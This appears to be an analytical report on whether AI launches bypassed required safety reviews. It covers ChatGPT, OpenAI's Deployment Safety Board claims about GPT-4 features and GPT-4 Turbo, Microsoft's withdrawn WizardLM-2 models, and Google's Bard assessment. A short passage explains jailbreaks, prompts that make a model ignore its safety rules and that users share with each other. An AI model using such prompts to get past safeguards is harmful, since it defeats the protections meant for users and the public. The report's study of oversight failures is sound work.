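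Schizer's opinion has limits because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering questions premised on Musk's lawyers proving their version of events. His distinction between overseeing and managing also helps Altman a little. A board that only oversees does not approve each product, and a chief executive who reported every new feature would overwhelm the directors. OpenAI could have had a duty to keep its board accurately informed about the company's direction without having to tell it about every launch.

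Even so, the board probably needed to know about ChatGPT before its launch. OpenAI's mission was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and offering a conversational model to the general public bore on that mission more than an ordinary product would. The outside directors also had few ways to influence a launch. Their main power was to dismiss Altman, and he said on a podcast in 2024 that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work". So they needed to hear of important decisions early, while a question or an objection might still change the outcome.

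The directors share some of the responsibility. Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed, which implies that the problem was already familiar by November 2022. A board can ask its chief executive to list planned launches at each meeting, or pass a resolution requiring notice of any product for the general public. If the directors did neither, Altman broke no specific instruction by not telling them about ChatGPT. If they had asked for such information and he left ChatGPT out, his conduct was much more serious, whatever OpenAI's bylaws required.

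### Whether anyone reviewed ChatGPT

It is harder to say whether the launch also bypassed a required safety review, because it is unclear whether the DSB or any other internal body reviewed ChatGPT.

According to Microsoft, the DSB already existed when ChatGPT launched, but ChatGPT may not have needed its review. GPT-3.5 was less capable than GPT-4 and may have fallen below the unpublished thresholds for review. If so, OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT without consulting the DSB and still followed the rules.

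Another possibility is that the DSB reviewed GPT-3.5 before developers gained access to it in March 2022, and OpenAI might have treated that approval as covering ChatGPT. Whether the approval did cover ChatGPT would depend on whether it allowed for further training and for use by the general public.

The Atlantic's report that people in safety roles missed the launch suggests that ChatGPT did not go through a wide-ranging safety review beforehand. After such a review, the company would have had trouble keeping the launch from its safety staff. But the report does not say that all of them missed it, and a few could have tested the chatbot without telling the rest.

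In her deposition, Toner described the DSB's procedures as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were looser in its early years. A review in 2022 might have consisted of a short meeting and a few messages and left no formal approval, so missing paperwork is weak evidence that no review took place.

On present evidence, OpenAI did not inform its outside directors about ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it bypassed a required review. Some critics cite the launch as an example of skipped safety procedures. They may be right, but they would first need to identify which procedure OpenAI skipped.

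### Previews and existing technology

The defence that ChatGPT only previewed an existing model is partly true, which makes the case difficult for any system of review. Two products can share a base model and still carry different risks. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, so its users were talking to a different version from the one developers had been using since March. ChatGPT also let members of the public type whatever they liked, whereas a developer building a tool to summarise contracts, for instance, can decide what goes into the model and what comes out.

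Some faults are more likely to surface when a model has more users. One example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper noting that OpenAI's products had been criticized over jailbreaks, according to Local News Matters. Most people never try to write a jailbreak, but among 100,000 users a few hundred might, and they can post the ones that work for others to copy. Reviewers who had approved the same base model for a small number of business customers would have had little reason to test for jailbreaks.

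A preview can still be a sensible way to launch, because it tells users to expect mistakes and lets the developer fix them before promising more. If the developer also limits who can join, a preview exposes far fewer people to any fault that reviewers missed. OpenAI called ChatGPT a preview but opened it to the public, and its staff had badly underestimated how many people would use it.

A company that exempts a launch from review because it is called a "preview" is therefore relying on a forecast of the product's appeal. The product's own team usually makes that forecast, and they want to launch and may be wrong. A safer rule would depend on facts the company can check beforehand, such as whether the model has had new training and whether anyone outside an approved list can use it. Either criterion would have required a review of ChatGPT.

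Such a rule would slow down useful repairs, including safety fixes, because developers retrain their models often and every small change would need a full review. A company could reduce these delays by giving minor updates a short review and keeping the full one for new audiences or new abilities. ChatGPT would still have needed a full review, because it gave the general public a model that OpenAI had previously offered to developers.

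### The board papers and the launch decision

The dispute over whether the board had notice of the launch should be easy to settle from OpenAI's own files. An investigator would start with the board's papers and minutes for the months before 30 November 2022, then search the executives' messages to the outside directors for mentions of the chatbot, including under any working titles. Heath describes thousands of pages of evidence that the court unsealed in January 2026, so some of these documents may already be public.

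What else the directors were told that autumn could also help show whether the omission was deliberate. Somebody probably chose to leave out ChatGPT if the board's papers described smaller product changes. If the papers covered only money and staffing, the omission looks more like a habit, which is how Toner described it. The failure to tell the board would be harder to excuse if a director had asked in writing for news of upcoming products.

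The investigator should then compare these papers with the message or minute in which executives agreed to release ChatGPT. That document should show when they decided, which version they approved and whether anyone responsible for safety had signed off. If they decided before the last board meeting of the autumn and the papers for that meeting don't mention it, they missed an opportunity to tell the directors. If they decided after that meeting, the investigator need only check whether anyone sent the directors a message before the launch.

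## What OpenAI's overseers were told about reviews of GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

Two other complaints concern what Altman reportedly said about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Insiders allege that in late 2022 he told OpenAI's outside directors the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that he later told her the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from the DSB's review. According to other evidence, that model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

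Neither statement is known to have led OpenAI to skip a review. Murati testified that she checked the claim about the lawyers and put the model through review anyway. The accounts of the three enhancements cover only what the directors heard, so it is unclear whether the two unapproved ones reached users without approval.

### The three enhancements

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the enhancements as "somewhat controversial" and dates Altman's statement to winter 2022, which almost certainly means the end of that year. In a deposition passage reprinted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner mentions a demonstration of GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, and the directors are unlikely to have discussed additions to a model they had not yet seen. OpenAI was therefore probably still a few months from announcing GPT-4 when Altman spoke.

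McCauley's deposition supports part of this account. A lawyer read her a list of incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. She answered, "Yes, that was a factor," about Altman's statement that the safety board had approved all three enhancements.

McCauley's answer is good evidence that the directors held the episode against Altman. It is weaker evidence that his statement was false, because the lawyer supplied the description and she only agreed that it had mattered. The lawyer called this statement a "representation" and the later one about GPT-4 Turbo a "misrepresentation", though the difference may be accidental. The claim that the DSB had approved only one enhancement comes from Hagey's sources, who described what Toner learned, and not from anything McCauley said in this exchange.

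Neither McCauley's answer nor the summary of Hagey's reporting names the three enhancements or explains how Toner found out. The names would matter because letting the model read longer documents adds little danger, while letting it send emails and buy things on a user's behalf adds more. If the enhancements were controversial, somebody had presumably objected to them, and a director would have had good reason to ask about the objection. But most directors would stop asking once they heard that a specialist board had considered and approved the enhancements.

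The DSB had some months to finish reviewing the other two features before GPT-4 officially came out. If it approved both in January, Altman's statement was premature, but the company broke no rule about launches. OpenAI may instead have dropped the two features.

Altman could have made an honest mistake. A member of staff might have told him that the DSB had approved all three features, or he might have heard "reviewed" and repeated it as "approved". Toner thought the DSB's early procedures were loose, so it may not always have been obvious when it had reached a decision. But the error was also convenient for Altman, who wanted to release the features. One such error is weak evidence that he meant to mislead. The directors thought they had seen a pattern, which would be stronger evidence, but only if the other incidents also happened as they believed.

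### The lawyers' supposed exemption

The jury in Musk's lawsuit watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account of what she said about the DSB. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No."

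Murati said that after speaking to Altman she went to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She found a "misalignment" between the two men, whose accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

This wording leaves some room for a misunderstanding. Kwon might have told Altman that the model probably didn't need a review but that he wanted to look into it, and Altman might have passed on only the first half. That would explain why the accounts differed, and it would make Altman careless rather than dishonest. *OpenAI #12*, a blog digest by thezvi of Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, gives a harsher version, in which the head lawyer says he never told Altman any such thing. None of these accounts quotes Kwon directly, although he is the only person besides Altman who knows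 what the legal department told Altman.

There is little reason to doubt that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, although Murati does not name it in Peters's report. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, answered questions about the episode on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, calls the episode "the Turbo matter" and asks about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley's deposition and thezvi's digest also name GPT-4 Turbo.

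### One witness or three

Murati, Sutskever and McCauley have all given evidence about the GPT-4 Turbo claim. Sutskever and McCauley seem to have learned almost everything they knew about it from Murati, so their evidence probably adds little independent corroboration.

Before Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When Eddy questioned him about it, Sutskever agreed that all its screenshots came from Murati and said he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever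 said he had thought he knew, but only second-hand, and added, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

McCauley agreed that the GPT-4 Turbo claim was among the reasons for the dismissal and said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", presumably the ones in Sutskever's memo. So the directors had some documentary evidence, but it came from the person making the complaint.

Eddy's questions weakened the memo's credibility more than Murati's, because Murati had spoken to both Altman and Kwon herself. How far the screenshots support her depends on who wrote the messages in them. If one showed Altman telling her that the lawyers had cleared the model, and another showed Kwon contradicting him, they would nearly settle the matter. A message in which Murati described the conversations would show only that she gave the same account in 2023 as she later gave under oath, though that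 would rule out her having made it up for the trial.

### Conflicting accounts of the launch

During the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo contended that Altman had released "ChatGPT-4 Turbo" without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Thezvi's digest also refers to a decision not to put the model through the safety board. Both accounts conflict with Murati's, in which she prevented the review from being bypassed.

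Murati's version is much better supported, because she testified under oath about something she had done herself. Molo was putting assumptions to Schizer, Musk's paid expert, and a lawyer's assumptions are not evidence. Thezvi was summarising a newspaper article more than a year before the jury heard Murati.

Both versions could be partly true if GPT-4 Turbo reached some outside users before the DSB had finished reviewing it. Murati's testimony, as Peters reports it, does not include the date of the review or the launch. Unless those dates emerge and show otherwise, the GPT-4 Turbo episode is best described as a prevented bypass.

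Some reports have also confused this episode with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. In McCauley's deposition, the lawyer asked about the three enhancements, the India test and the GPT-4 Turbo claim in separate questions, and she said yes to each. The confusion may have arisen because the jury heard about both the test and GPT-4 Turbo on 7 May. According to TechCrunch, Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, described the India test as a deployment before the DSB had evaluated the model. Schizer then answered Molo's questions about GPT-4 Turbo.

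### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

A lawyer could have honestly believed that GPT-4 Turbo did not need DSB review. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, and the published description of its rules does not make clear when an upgraded version needs a new review. Thezvi, who is otherwise very critical of Altman, thought leaving the DSB out in this case was "not crazy".

But even a good argument for an exemption has to be accepted by someone with the power to grant it. A company lawyer can advise on what a rule means but may not have that power. The DSB was a joint body, so OpenAI's legal department probably could not have excused a model from its review without at least telling Microsoft. Even if Kwon had said exactly what Altman attributed to him, Murati would have had reason to ask whether the DSB agreed.

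Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that OpenAI had released the model without review, which Murati's testimony contradicts. It still applies to the alleged false statement about the lawyers, since a chief executive who misreports legal advice is a problem for a board whether or not anyone acts on what he says. The case for Altman is that no harm followed and that executives often misreport each other's views. That is a fair point about most office business but less persuasive about a safety review, which is supposed to work even when the company's leaders are in a hurry.

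### The lawsuit and the witnesses' interests

Most of this evidence became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission to which he had donated $38 million. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the for-profit structure. His two claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had followed the DSB's rules.

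The DSB came up at the trial mainly because Altman's honesty was at issue. Before the trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case was partly about whether the jury would believe the witnesses. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Because the lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, they had a reason to present each incident as unfavorably as possible. Molo's claim that GPT-4 Turbo had no review may be an example.

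OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself was motivated by sour grapes and wanted to damage a rival to his own AI company.

Murati now competes with OpenAI too, but she was not an eager witness for Musk. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and said that after his dismissal the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also volunteered that she put the model through review, which makes the story less damaging to Altman. Someone who wanted to ruin him would probably have left that out. But her account flatters her, because in it she is the executive who made sure the rule was followed.

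Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, and he has since founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence. But he testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had grown since he left. Heath reports that Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023. Sutskever also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His admission that he had relied on second-hand information is believable, even though it helped a company in which he had a financial interest, because he had no first-hand knowledge to offer and his answers about the screenshots and Kwon were specific.

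McCauley had resigned after Altman's return and had an obvious interest in showing that she and her colleagues had good reasons to dismiss him. This calls for some caution about how she described the incidents, but it doesn't affect her evidence that the directors had seen screenshots.

### Altman's and OpenAI's answers

Altman's reported answers at the trial were about his honesty in general. When Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." Ruwitch reports that under further questioning he conceded that he had not always been truthful and acknowledged having heard people say that business associates had called him a liar. Neither Ruwitch nor Axios reports an answer from him about the three enhancements or what Kwon had told him.

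OpenAI had responded to earlier criticism, in Toner's 2024 podcast interview, by saying that WilmerHale's review had found Altman's dismissal was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

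McCauley counted two statements by Altman about safety reviews among the reasons for the dismissal. WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with both complaints being true. The directors could have thought GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo safe and still have dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them about the reviews. Thezvi, who thinks the dismissal was justified, also argues that it was about dishonesty and mistreatment of staff, not AI safety. OpenAI's statement concerns why the directors acted and leaves open whether Altman had misinformed them.

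Eddy asked Sutskever whether he knew that GPT-4 Turbo had "actually" gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had opposed this. Her questions hint at a more direct defence, that the review took place and Altman may not have objected to it. If he didn't object, it is harder to believe that he made up a legal opinion to avoid the review. Eddy's questions, like Molo's, are not evidence, but Murati's testimony supports the suggestion that the review took place.

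### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Its role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW, 2026).

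The claims failed because they were filed too late, so the jury also left other questions unanswered. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) mentions two: whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, and whether Musk's own efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff counted against him.

Musk sued too late because his complaint was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, which went back much further than the three-year limit. The verdict therefore had little to do with the DSB. Altman's alleged statements about the enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo date from late 2022 and 2023, less than two years before Musk sued in 2024, so the limit could not have excluded a complaint about them.

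No court has decided whether Altman misinformed the directors or Murati, so OpenAI's victory does not clear him of either allegation. The evidence is stronger for the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, because a named witness described under oath what she heard and what she did next.

### Taking someone's word for it

In both episodes, Altman reportedly cited someone else's decision rather than giving his own opinion. He told the directors that the DSB had approved the three enhancements, and he told Murati that the lawyers had already decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. Such a statement tends to end a discussion, because the listener would have to question the chief executive's word and not just his judgement.

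Such a claim also takes some effort to check. Murati could do it because Kwon was a colleague and she knew whom to ask. It was harder for an outside director. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and a director who visits that rarely may not know who sits on the DSB. She could ask Altman for proof, but that would tell him she wasn't sure she believed him.

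The directors' case against Altman had the same weakness. Sutskever believed what Murati told him about Kwon and, without asking Kwon, put it in a memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to various people named in the memo, Sutskever said it "didn't occur to me". He now thinks that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". A short message to Kwon would have tested both Altman's claim and Sutskever's accusation.

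A formal approval ought to leave a document behind, and asking to see it should take a few minutes. Executives can't ask for paperwork every time a colleague tells them something, because the company would get very little done, but they should know before a launch if nobody can find the record of a formal approval.

### A signed approval and a written exemption

The directors needed a separate signed approval for each of the three enhancements. Each approval should have stated the feature, the version of GPT-4 it applied to, who could use it and on what conditions, the date, and who approved it for OpenAI and Microsoft. A single approval for "GPT-4 enhancements" would not have been enough, because it could have hidden that only one feature had been approved. If Altman had attached the separate approvals to the board's papers, Toner would have seen during the meeting that two of the three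 were missing. An investigator could still use the same documents today to check whether either of the other two features reached users before it was approved.

GPT-4 Turbo should have had a written exemption that named its author. If the legal department had really cleared the model, Kwon or one of his staff could have written a page stating which version was exempt, which part of the DSB's rules the exemption relied on, and what it assumed about the model, such as that it was no more capable than the GPT-4 the DSB had already reviewed. Someone with the power to waive the review would then have had to countersign the page, and Microsoft should have received a copy. The author might still have been wrong, but Murati would have known whose opinion it was without comparing two conversations. If no lawyer had been willing to sign, the model would have gone to the DSB as usual.

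## Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and the missed toxicity test, 2024

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team put WizardLM-2, a family of language models, online for anyone to download. Within about half a day, the team removed the models and apologised for missing a toxicity test that its release process required. This is the clearest admission in any of the reported cases, and there is no sign that the team skipped the test on purpose. Microsoft could do very little to correct the mistake because people had already copied the models.

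### The models

The WizardLM team, which shares its name with its models, was based in China and worked for Microsoft Research Asia, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). WizardLM (2024) announced three sizes, 7B, 70B and 8x22B, where B stands for a billion weights. The largest is a "mixture of experts", which contains eight sub-networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Because the eight share some weights, the total is 141 billion, not 176 billion.

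The team built this model from Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released the week before, and trained it further on material that other AI models had written or graded. *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun et al., 2024) describes one part of the method. The model in training and a rival model answer the same question, and a third model scores both answers from 1 to 10. If the rival wins, its answer becomes an example for the next round of training. In the paper's experiments, the team also removed toxic conversations from the training material, but this does not replace testing the finished model's output for toxicity.

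The team reported that its 8x22B model was better than any other open model, meaning one whose weights outsiders can download. In blind comparisons, people clearly preferred its answers to those of Command R Plus, a leading open model, and the original GPT-4. It did only slightly worse than a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The team left ties out of these results, which can make a small lead look larger.

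Scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten, were similar. *MT-Bench Results*, a table posted by the user 0-hero on Hugging Face, the website where the team had published the weights, lists 9.12 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, 8.66 for Mistral's own chat version of the same base model and 9.32 for the GPT-4 Turbo preview. An AI grader may score a model too highly if the model learned by competing before an AI judge, so the lead over other open models could be smaller than it looks, but many people would still want the model.

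### Half a day online

The Information reported that the models were released on Tuesday, but the team's announcement is dated Monday, 15 April. The team also announced them on X, where each post's identification number includes the time of posting. By these numbers, the team posted the announcement at 11.47 p.m. on Monday, Beijing time, and its apology, which FavTutor reproduces, at 1.10 p.m. the next day.

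A user on Hugging Face noted that the weights had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier and asked whether they would come back. The WizardLM team replied that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". It said it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process", namely toxicity testing, which all new models had to complete. The team promised to finish the test quickly and re-release the models.

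Hugging Face announced that the team had made all its open models and datasets private, not just WizardLM-2, in both its own account and Microsoft's. People had been downloading these models more than 100,000 times a month, and some demonstrations built on them would now fail. Hugging Face was still trying to reach the team and Microsoft, which suggests that nobody had warned the site.

The team's explanation is believable. The team gave it within a day even though it was embarrassing, whereas Microsoft at first denied the test of GPT-4 in India. The explanation also fits the team's record on Hugging Face, where it last changed its older models in January 2024. A rule that Microsoft introduced after that could easily have been new to the researchers in April.

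They may also have been in a hurry. Mixtral-8x22B had been public for about a week, and other developers were releasing their own versions of it. Haste could make a team forget an unfamiliar step, but it isn't evidence that anyone decided to skip it. According to The Information, the company removed the model after realising it hadn't been adequately tested for safety. So somebody at Microsoft checked the release against the rules, but only after outsiders had the weights.

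### Which review the team missed

The team mentioned only the toxicity test, but an unnamed employee told The Information that Microsoft's policies required the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to approve any AI model before publication. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 description of a joint board with OpenAI for frontier models above certain thresholds. OpenAI had no obvious part in WizardLM-2, and the 7B model was far from the frontier.

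The case of the 8x22B model is less clear. The DSB had reviewed GPT-4, and the team's own comparisons put its new model ahead of the original GPT-4. But these comparisons measure how much people like a model's answers, and a threshold for dangerous abilities might depend on something else. Microsoft may also have widened the board's remit by April 2024, or the employee may have used the board's name loosely to mean the company's whole release process. The employee said the board tested whether models could create violent or disturbing content, which sounds much like the toxicity test that the team had missed.

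Whichever body was responsible, the release was a bypass, and if the DSB's approval was also necessary, the team missed more than it admitted.

### What a toxicity test measures

A toxicity test measures how often a model produces insults, threats, obscenities and similar material. Testers send the model thousands of provocative prompts, and usually a second model classifies the replies. One run is not always enough, because a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly once and offensively the next time. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it ran several rounds of adversarial testing for this reason.

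Microsoft is not known to have published the details of its own test. OctoAI, which ran AI models for business customers, had put the 8x22B model on its service just before the withdrawal, and soon afterward it asked Vijil, a testing firm, to examine the model. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the prompts came from a public dataset, a model trained to provoke bad replies, and human experts.

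Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories. Averaged over the categories, WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the time, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model the team had built it on. The difference was widest for insults, where WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of the time and the base model 75.6%. Based on the individual results, WizardLM-2 failed on about 112 prompts. Two of those were among the 50 adversarial attacks, all of which the base model passed.

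OctoAI also claimed a clear lead over Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older chat model that it scored at 92.93%. That figure seems to be a mistake, because the model's nine results average 98.49%, which puts the two models about level.

OctoAI wanted customers for the model and Vijil wanted customers for its tests, so neither was impartial. Even so, the results suggest that this release did little additional harm of the kind the test measures, because anyone who wanted a model of this size that produced toxic language could already download Mixtral-8x22B, which did worse on the test.

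The team did not have these results when it published the models, so the good score was partly luck. Passing the missed toxicity test also would not have shown that WizardLM-2 was safe in other ways, since a model could be polite and still help someone break into a computer network.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Within hours, several people had downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove WizardLM-2 from the internet. The withdrawal also helped spread it. OctoAI described Reddit users clamouring for a model they assumed must be toxic.

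One of the copies was still available in July 2026, more than two years later. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page listed 9,808 downloads over the previous month. The number of users may be lower, because one person or automated system can download the files repeatedly, but the model was still in use.

The team had released the 7B and 8x22B models under Apache 2.0, an irrevocable licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work. Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant this licence without completing the release process. It is uncertain whether a court would have agreed. Even if it had, Microsoft could have acted only against the copies it could find, and it could not have deleted files from private computers.

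A hosted model is different because the weights stay on the developer's servers and users see only the answers. The developer can close access for everyone with one change, which prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. The developer can also add protection later, as Microsoft did when it limited the length of Bing's conversations. On its cloud platform, Microsoft had turned on a filter for harmful content by default for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but someone who runs the same kind of model at home can leave the filter out.

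The same is true of instructions about how to use a model. WizardLM asked users to begin every conversation with a particular text to guarantee the quality of the answers, but it couldn't make them do so or stop them from training the model further to remove whatever restraint it had. An approver can enforce conditions on a hosted launch, but users can ignore most conditions once open weights are uploaded, so the review beforehand matters more.

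Removing the originals also meant that users who wanted the authentic model had to trust strangers, any of whom could have altered the weights. gobean (2024), who uploaded another copy, said it came from the source on release day and was the only set of weights the uploader trusted to match the original. An official list of file fingerprints would have let people check such claims, although Microsoft might not have wanted to help them use a model it had withdrawn.

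The withdrawal did work for the 70B model. On launch day the team had said it would release those weights in the coming days, but it had not done so when it took the others down, so there was no official file to copy.

Open publication had the clear benefit of letting Vijil test the model within days without asking Microsoft's permission, whereas outsiders have never been able to examine the version of GPT-4 that reportedly reached users in India. Such tests are valuable, but outsiders can run them just as well on a model that has first passed Microsoft's own test.

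### No official return

Neither Microsoft nor the team is known to have announced that the toxicity test was complete or to have published a result. About a week after the release, Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The team's older models came back, and its Hugging Face organisation page from around the end of 2024 lists ten of them, but not WizardLM-2. In June 2026, the account that had carried the apology listed no public models.

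The researchers kept working with the model, at least for a time. In a July 2024 paper, Luo and colleagues list "WizardLM-2-8x22B-0415", whose last four digits match the release date, among the models that a newer one had to beat. They also credit their training method with a pivotal role in WizardLM-2's success. The team was evidently free to write about the model even though it had not been re-released.

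The model may have failed Microsoft's test, but Vijil's results make this less likely, unless Microsoft used a much stricter standard. It may have passed but been held back over some other objection. Microsoft might also have decided that a second release would bring more bad publicity than benefit, especially since anyone who wanted the model could already get a copy. Without a statement from the company, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

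### A test attached to the upload

Microsoft required a toxicity test before release, and the researchers seem to have had no objection to it. But they could evidently upload the weights without showing anyone a test result, so the rule depended on their remembering it. Relying on memory was a poor arrangement because this step had changed since their last release.

Microsoft may have had an understandable reason for not requiring approval at this step. Researchers often share code, data and small models, and most of these releases are harmless. Requiring approval for each one would slow researchers down, and it may have seemed excessive for a team that had been publishing models for about a year. But a toxicity test like Vijil's is largely automatic, and a short wait is justified when an upload can't be reversed.

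The check could be simple. Software can calculate a fingerprint, a short string of characters, from a model's files, and changing even one weight changes the string. Testers would record the fingerprint in their report when they finished. Microsoft's upload tool would then recalculate it and block publication unless a completed test had the same fingerprint. WizardLM-2 would have needed a separate report for each size, so a good result for the 7B model could not have cleared the 8x22B model for release.

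The tool would have to be the only way to publish in Microsoft's name, so researchers could not have the password to the company's Hugging Face account. They could still publish from their own account, as this team had, so Microsoft would also have to keep the finished weights where nobody could copy them to an outside site until the test was complete. With both measures, the team would have learned about the new step from an error message on Monday night, while Microsoft still had the only copies.

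## Bard and GPT-4o: reviews reported to have been altered or rushed

Google launched its chatbot Bard on 21 March 2023, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Both companies assessed the risks before launch, so the complaints differ from the one about WizardLM-2, whose makers forgot a test. Insiders say that a Google director rewrote her reviewers' assessment of Bard and removed their advice against launching it. Insiders also say that OpenAI's testers had to fit their work on catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date the company's leaders had set.

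A company can do a review badly and still follow its own rules. Whether the Bard or GPT-4o launch bypassed a required review depends on how much time the company's rules required, whether the reviewers had to agree, and who made the final decision.

### Google's rules before Bard

Google adopted a set of AI Principles in 2018, and a central team called Responsible Innovation reviewed projects against them. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the procedure. A product team "can request" a review before a launch. The reviewers rate the risk of harm, work with the team on any serious problems, and then approve the project, approve it with conditions or withhold approval. If a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business leaders, makes the final decision.

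Google's other descriptions differ on how much power the reviewers had. According to *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, reviewers decide whether the company should pursue an application, unless it might affect several products. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* says they "provide launch guidance", which sounds more like advice. Neither the post nor the one-page summary mentions a minimum review time or a separate procedure for experiments.

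Bard may not have needed a review. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, quotes two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. A general chatbot doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. If Bard's review was voluntary, the launch didn't bypass a required review, regardless of how Google handled the review.

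Google's earlier practice suggests it treated chatbots more strictly than that. The first version of Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that had gone through eleven separate reviews by the time of the Google report. AI Test Kitchen, a website where outsiders could try experimental uses of LaMDA, had needed several reviews of its own.

### The pressure to launch

Google's leaders responded to ChatGPT's success by declaring a "code red" in December 2022, and the company proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which cited the New York Times.

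Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then met executives from the Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of another Times article, describes a recording, reviewed by the Times, in which Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, told her staff about the meeting. According to Gennai, Walker called AI the company's priority and said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. A few years earlier, Google had decided that Meena, a similar chatbot it announced in 2020, was too risky to release.

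Gennai also prepared her own team for compromises. Google scored each product in several categories to measure whether it was ready for the public. Insurance Journal reports that, at a meeting that December, she said a product still needed 100% in categories such as child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. A company that changes its pass mark before a review has not broken its own rule, provided that the person who made the change had the authority to do so.

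### What happened to the Bard assessment

Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch. One employee found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. These staff opinions were not part of the formal review.

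In the formal assessment in March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended that Google block the launch because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Gennai removed that recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process cited in Communications Today.

Bloomberg's sources gave a slightly different account, in which Gennai "overruled" the evaluation. Overruling an evaluation leaves it intact, so the director's superiors can read it and see that she disagreed with it, whereas altering the text may hide the disagreement from later readers.

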